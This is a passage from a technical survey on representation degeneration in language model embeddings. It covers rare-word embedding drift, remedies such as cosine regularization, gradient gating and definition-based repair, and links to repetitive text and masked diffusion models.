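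The argument doesn't establish how strong the effect is, because a dot product of −0.001 satisfies the condition but barely lowers any score. Measurements from trained models are more convincing. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) found that the dot product of two hidden states was almost never negative in their language models. In that case, the opposite of any hidden state is an almost uniformly negative direction.

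### From absent words to rare ones

A rare word does occur sometimes, and training then pulls its embedding towards the hidden states that should predict it. Gao and colleagues treat this as a small disturbance. They write the word's loss as $(1-\epsilon)f+\epsilon g$, where $f$ comes from sentences without the word, $g$ from sentences with it, and $\epsilon$ is the share of sentences that contain it. Suppose that $f$ curves upward everywhere with strength at least $\alpha$, that $g$ curves downward with strength at most $\beta$, and that $|g|$ stays below $B$. If $\epsilon<\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, the best embedding $e^*_\epsilon$ for the whole loss stays close to the best embedding $e^*$ for $f$ alone:

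$$\lVert e^*-e^*_\epsilon\rVert^2\le\frac{4\epsilon B}{\alpha-\epsilon(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With all three constants equal to 1, the embedding of a word that appears in one sentence out of 1,000 ends up within 0.06 of $e^*$, and that of a word in one sentence out of ten ends up within 0.71. Almost all sentences contain neither of two rare words, so the words have nearly the same values of $f$ and their embeddings should end up close together. Most of a vocabulary is rare in this sense. Even "is" makes up only about 1% of the translation data.

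The proof assumes that the rest of the network has finished training, but in practice the hidden states and embeddings change together. Gao and colleagues also did not estimate the three constants. BERT can also handle rare words through the separate bias that each word has in the output stage. Lowering that bias reduces $p_i$, which weakens the push without moving the embedding.

With weight tying, this push on the output weights also moves the input embeddings, as in Jiang and colleagues' explanation of biased embedding tables. In an untied model, an absent word's input embedding would receive no gradient from the prediction loss.

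### Penalizing similar embeddings

Gao and colleagues' remedy, cosine regularization, adds the average cosine between all pairs of embeddings to the loss:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{pred}}+\frac{\gamma}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\hat e_i\cdot\hat e_j,\qquad \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\hat e_i\cdot\hat e_j=\Big\lVert\sum_i\hat e_i\Big\rVert^2-N$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the usual loss, $\hat e_i$ is embedding $i$ rescaled to length 1, $N$ is the vocabulary size, and $\gamma$ was 1 in the experiments. The second formula makes the penalty quick to compute and shows that the penalty acts only on the direction the embeddings share. If half of them pointed along (1, 0) and half along (−1, 0), the penalty would be at its minimum even though all the embeddings lay on one line.

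The method improved language modeling and translation. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100.

| Task | Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text | Perplexity | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| The same, with a cache of recent words | Perplexity | 52.0 | 50.0 |
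| English to German, base model | BLEU | 27.30 | 28.38 |
| English to German, larger model | BLEU | 28.40 | 28.94 |
| German to English, base model | BLEU | 31.00 | 31.93 |

Much of the perplexity gain may come from software differences between the baseline and the penalized model. When Zhang and colleagues reran the first comparison with the same software for both models, perplexity was 64.30 without the penalty and 64.13 with it. On another dataset, updating the software library alone lowered perplexity from 56.18 to 54.94, more than any penalty they tested did.

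They also proved that the penalty cannot reliably prevent the drift. For an absent word with embedding $e$, the penalty adds the term $\hat e\cdot c$ to the loss, where $c=\frac{2\gamma}{N^2}\sum_j\hat e_j$ sums over the other words. This term depends on the direction of $e$ but not on its length, so it cannot stop the embedding from growing. It can even add to the drift. In the numerical case, if the other words point on average along (1, 0), the penalty pushes an absent word towards (−1, 0), the direction in which the prediction loss already moves it. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be common, because training aligns the words that occur with their hidden states.

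A second theorem covers cases where the penalty and the loss favor different directions for a word's embedding. Turning the embedding changes the penalty by at most about $4\gamma/N$, or 0.00013 for a vocabulary of 30,000 with $\gamma = 1$. The loss determines the direction if avoiding the uniformly negative directions would raise the loss by more than that. This is guaranteed if an embedding outside those directions would give the word an average probability above roughly $4/N$. Zhang and colleagues report that many low-frequency words in their trained models meet this condition. It is a demanding one, since $4/N$ is four times an equal share of the probability and at most a quarter of the vocabulary can exceed it at once.

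Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Laplacian regularization, pulls two embeddings together in proportion to the similarity of the hidden states that predict them. Its penalty grows with distance, so embeddings stay finite. It lowered test perplexity by up to 0.83, but training failed to converge when the penalty was strong. Nearly all the similarities were positive, so the penalty pulled the whole vocabulary together. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem.

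### A cone or a displaced ball

The same gradient suggests that the word embeddings may form something closer to a ball shifted away from the origin than a narrow cone, though the ball looks like a cone from the origin. At each position, the embedding of every wrong word moves in the direction $-h_i$, and only the size of the step differs between words. Frequent words are also wrong at most positions, so they drift too.

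Subtracting the mean vector tests this. On the exponential isotropy score, it raises the embedding table of uncased BERT-base from 0.39 to 0.98 and that of the smallest GPT-2 from 0.12 to 0.91. RoBERTa-large improves less, from 0.07 to 0.64. BERT's vocabulary also has 994 reserved entries that never appeared in pre-training. Rare words behave much like these absent ones, since the reserved entries have an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with some of the rarest ordinary tokens, compared with 0.27 for a group of common tokens.

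A shared offset in the embeddings does not affect the output probabilities, because adding the same vector to every embedding changes all the scores at a position by the same amount before the softmax. If the embedding table limits what a model can express, the cause must be something that remains after centering, such as the grouping of words by frequency. In the blog post *How word frequency affects language models*, Godey found that the strongest singular directions of BERT's embedding table correlate with word frequency, with coefficients of up to about 0.25.

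At each position, plain gradient descent on the output weights moves the correct word's embedding by $(1-p)h$ and the other words' embeddings by steps that sum to $-(1-p)h$. The average embedding would therefore stay where it started, with many rare words moving a little one way and a few frequent words moving far the other way. BERT was trained with the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. This enlarges the small, steady pushes on rare words and is a likely source of the displacement of the whole table. The gradients that reach the table through its role as input could also contribute.

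### Weakening the push on rare words

*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* tests whether rare words start the degeneration. The researchers trained a six-layer decoder on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and divided the vocabulary into the most frequent 30% of tokens, the middle 50% and the rarest 20%. In plots from early training, the embeddings of the rare group moved away first and those of the other groups followed.

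The researchers then froze the embeddings of the rare group at their random starting values. The isotropy score of the whole embedding table rose from 0.293 to 0.739, and that of the frequent tokens rose from 0.426 to 0.840, although the frequent tokens trained as usual. Perplexity improved slightly on frequent tokens, from 16.58 to 16.48, but rose from 814 to 3,018 on the frozen rare tokens. When they unfroze the rare group partway through training, its isotropy dropped steeply, and the isotropy of the frequent group then fell too.

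To find the source, they split the gradient of a rare embedding $e_r$ into three parts:

$$\nabla_{e_r}L=\sum_{x_i=r}(p_i-1)h_i+\sum_{x_i\notin R}p_ih_i+\sum_{x_i\in R,\,x_i\neq r}p_ih_i$$

where $R$ is the set of rare tokens. The first sum pulls the embedding towards the hidden states that should predict it. The other sums push it away from the hidden states of common tokens and of other rare tokens. Blocking only the push from common tokens cut the perplexity of rare tokens almost tenfold compared with leaving it active. Blocking only the push from other rare tokens changed little.

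The remedy, adaptive gradient gating, scales down the push from common tokens on rare ones instead of removing it. It counts how often each token appeared during the last $K$ training steps, about one pass through the data, and multiplies the push on a rare token by that count divided by $K$. A token that appeared 100 times in 10,000 steps receives 1% of the usual push. A second gate protects the rarest tokens from the push of other rare tokens. The method was tested by training a 24-layer GPT-2 architecture from scratch with and without gating.

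| | Ordinary training | With gating | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, frequent tokens | 13.30 | 13.35 | |
| Perplexity, middle group | 146.47 | 146.44 | |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 438.67 | 75.39 | |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 15.51 | 15.51 | |
| Distinct rare tokens predicted | 91 | 345 | 300 |
| Distinct tokens predicted | 13,143 | 13,737 | 18,920 |
| Isotropy score of the table | 0.377 | 0.813 | |

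Rare tokens make up so little of the text that their large gain only offset a slight loss on frequent ones. Part of that gain could also arise because a weaker push raises the probability of rare tokens everywhere, including where they belong, even if their embeddings carry no more meaning than before.

The word-similarity tests give better evidence that the embeddings themselves improved. Correlation with human judgments rose from 33.6 to 55.1 on the MEN collection of rated word pairs, but only from 32.1 to 36.4 on a collection of rare words. In English-to-German translation, gating reached a BLEU score of 28.70 with the base model, slightly above the 28.38 reached with cosine regularization.

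### Embedding tables of pre-trained encoders

All these experiments trained models from scratch, but most users of encoders start from a pretrained model. Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, asked whether fine-tuning degrades such a model's token embeddings further. They studied RoBERTa-base and BART-large, an encoder-decoder pretrained to restore corrupted text. When they trained a randomly initialized transformer on news summaries, its embeddings fell into a narrow cone. BART's embeddings did not, even after many updates, and neither did RoBERTa's. They point to earlier findings that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's parameters nearly unchanged.

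The tables are uneven before fine-tuning starts, however, and worst for rare tokens.

| | Frequent tokens | Middle group | Rare tokens | Whole table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.694 | 0.501 | 0.315 | 0.504 |
| BART-large | 0.851 | 0.668 | 0.515 | 0.751 |

By this measure, both tables are far more isotropic than RoBERTa's last-layer vectors. But isotropy is only part of the problem. In BART, most neighbors of the rare token "everlasting" are unrelated to it in meaning.

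DefinitionEMB repairs the embeddings of rare words using their dictionary definitions. The researchers put a word and its Wiktionary definition into one text, hid or corrupted the word's tokens, and trained a copy of the encoder to reconstruct their embeddings from the definition. They minimized the squared distance to the existing embeddings across about 1.46 million examples. Definitions mostly use common words, which have good embeddings, so the network can learn a mapping from good inputs and apply it to words with poor embeddings. Before fine-tuning on a task, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the rarest tokens that occur in that task's data.

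They compared this with removing the mean and the ten strongest directions from the embedding table. The summarization scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one. The last column covers 65 news articles whose reference summaries contain at least 5% rare tokens.

| BART-large | Isotropy of the table | GLUE average | Four summarization collections | Summaries with many rare tokens |
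|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.751 | 90.3 | 45.58 | 34.99 |
| Strongest directions removed | 0.788 | 89.7 | 45.57 | 35.13 |
| DefinitionEMB | 0.876 | 90.5 | 45.72 | 36.11 |

The gain is negligible on ordinary text, as expected from a change to rare words. It exceeds one point on the articles with many rare tokens, but that sample is small.

Greater isotropy did not bring higher accuracy. This was clearest for RoBERTa, where removing directions from the embedding table raised isotropy to 0.624 but lowered the GLUE average from 88.0 to 87.6. DefinitionEMB raised isotropy only to 0.519 but increased the GLUE average to 88.3. Zhang, Li and Okumura argue that removing directions rearranges the vectors without adding meaning to rare tokens, and discards some of the existing meaning. In their probing test, a classifier used BART's last-layer vectors to identify a rare token as a small number,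 a large number or something else. Accuracy was 96.4% with the original table, 84.8% after removing directions and 98.3% with DefinitionEMB.

The correction also did not last through fine-tuning. Frequent tokens drifted away from the rest, and after enough updates the corrected table fell into the narrow cone that the original table had avoided. This may have happened because BART's other layers had learned to work with the original table.

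### Similar hidden states and repetitive text

In research on text generation, "degeneration" also refers to a fault in the generated text. A decoder that always picks the most probable next token (greedy search) often repeats the same sentence endlessly. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) connected the two meanings in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*. They found that GPT-2's last-layer vectors for tokens within a sentence had cosine similarities above 0.95, and argued that this similarity leads the model to repeat tokens.

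They proposed two changes. Contrastive training adds a penalty on every pair of tokens in a text whose cosine exceeds $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is a chosen margin. With $\rho=0.5$, a pair with a cosine of 0.95 costs 0.45, and a pair below 0.5 costs nothing. Contrastive search changes how the decoder chooses the next token. Among the $k$ most probable candidates it picks the $v$ with the highest value of

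$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v)-\alpha\max_j\cos(h_v,h_j)$$

where $h_v$ is the vector the model computes for the candidate and $h_j$ runs over all earlier tokens. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the candidates are "bank" with a probability of 0.5 and "river" with 0.3. If the highest cosine with an earlier token is 0.9 for "bank" and 0.4 for "river", the values are −0.34 and −0.12, and "river" wins. If the model's vectors are all alike and the cosines are 0.97 and 0.95, the values are −0.38 and −0.45, so the more probable "bank" wins as it would under greedy search. The method needs vectors that differ.

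The researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on WikiText-103 in three ways and had it continue Wikipedia passages. Unlikelihood training, the established alternative, directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. Nucleus sampling picks each token at random from the most likely ones. The diversity score is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct, and human text scores 0.95.

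| Training | Greedy search | Nucleus sampling | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Contrastive | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Contrastive training combined with contrastive search did best, and human raters also found its text more coherent and more fluent than text from nucleus sampling. But the first column is evidence against the proposed cause, because contrastive training made the hidden states distinct and greedy search still produced almost nothing but loops.

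A later study by two of the same researchers supports this. In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, Su and Collier (2022) measured 38 decoders in 16 languages, ranging from 117 million to 30 billion parameters. Only the small and medium English versions of GPT-2 had very similar token vectors, and contrastive search worked on the others without extra training. GPT-2-large was isotropic, yet its diversity score was only 5.4% under greedy search, compared with 92.5% under contrastive search.

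They use "isotropic" loosely. Their score is 1 minus the average cosine between tokens of the same text, which measures token uniformity more than the spread of the whole space. Their multilingual models all scored above 0.5, but a model whose tokens have an average cosine of 0.4 would score 0.6 and also count as isotropic. This partly explains why other researchers, using other measures, found anisotropy in many of the same kinds of model.

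Other explanations for the loops do not involve geometry. *MixCE* (2023) notes that some researchers blame noisy data and others the training objective. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output. In its experiments, blocking attention to repeated words during training made the loops much rarer, though this may raise perplexity. The paper concludes that unlikelihood training and several other remedies work because they penalize repetition in the data.

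### Text from masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models, such as the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, adapt BERT's training to text generation, mainly by changing the masking rate. For each text, training draws a rate $t$ between 0 and 1 at random, masks each token with probability $t$, and minimizes the masked-word loss over the masked positions. To generate an answer, the model starts with a sequence of mask symbols and replaces them with tokens over many steps.

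Some theories of degeneration apply to these models better than others. The loss is still a cross-entropy over the vocabulary, so each position pushes all the wrong words away from its hidden state, whatever the masking rate. Meng and colleagues' concern about dimensions reserved for mask symbols should matter less during generation, because the input contains mask symbols until the last step. It could matter again when the trained model is used to encode complete texts, because training inputs are nearly free of masks only when $t$ is close to 0.

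Few studies have measured the geometry of diffusion language models, but *DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) checked two, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, for collapse. Nam fine-tuned both with the diffusion loss plus a latent-prediction loss like Boukhari's, in which the model uses a text with 20% of its tokens masked to predict the target vector of the same text with 70% masked. The check was worthwhile because latent prediction alone had made T-JEPA's vectors collapse.

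Neither model collapsed. The effective rank of LLaDA's averaged text vectors was 42 to 44 after fine-tuning, compared with 42 to 43 in the original model, and Dream's was 43 to 44. These ranks are small for vectors with 4,096 and 3,584 dimensions, but they are weak evidence of rank deficiency because effective rank cannot exceed the number of texts in the sample, and averaging over tokens removes much of the variation. The comparison with the original model is more informative and shows that the added loss did no damage.

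The added loss improved task results somewhat. It raised LLaDA's accuracy on grade-school math problems by an average of 1.8 points over three runs with a gentle training schedule. Gains were larger with a more aggressive schedule, where results without the added loss varied by almost nine points between runs. With the added loss, the hidden states moved 1.3 to 3.6 times as far from their original values as in ordinary fine-tuning, while the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia text changed less. As in Boukhari's hybrid, the word-prediction loss remained throughout training, which probably kept the vectors apart.
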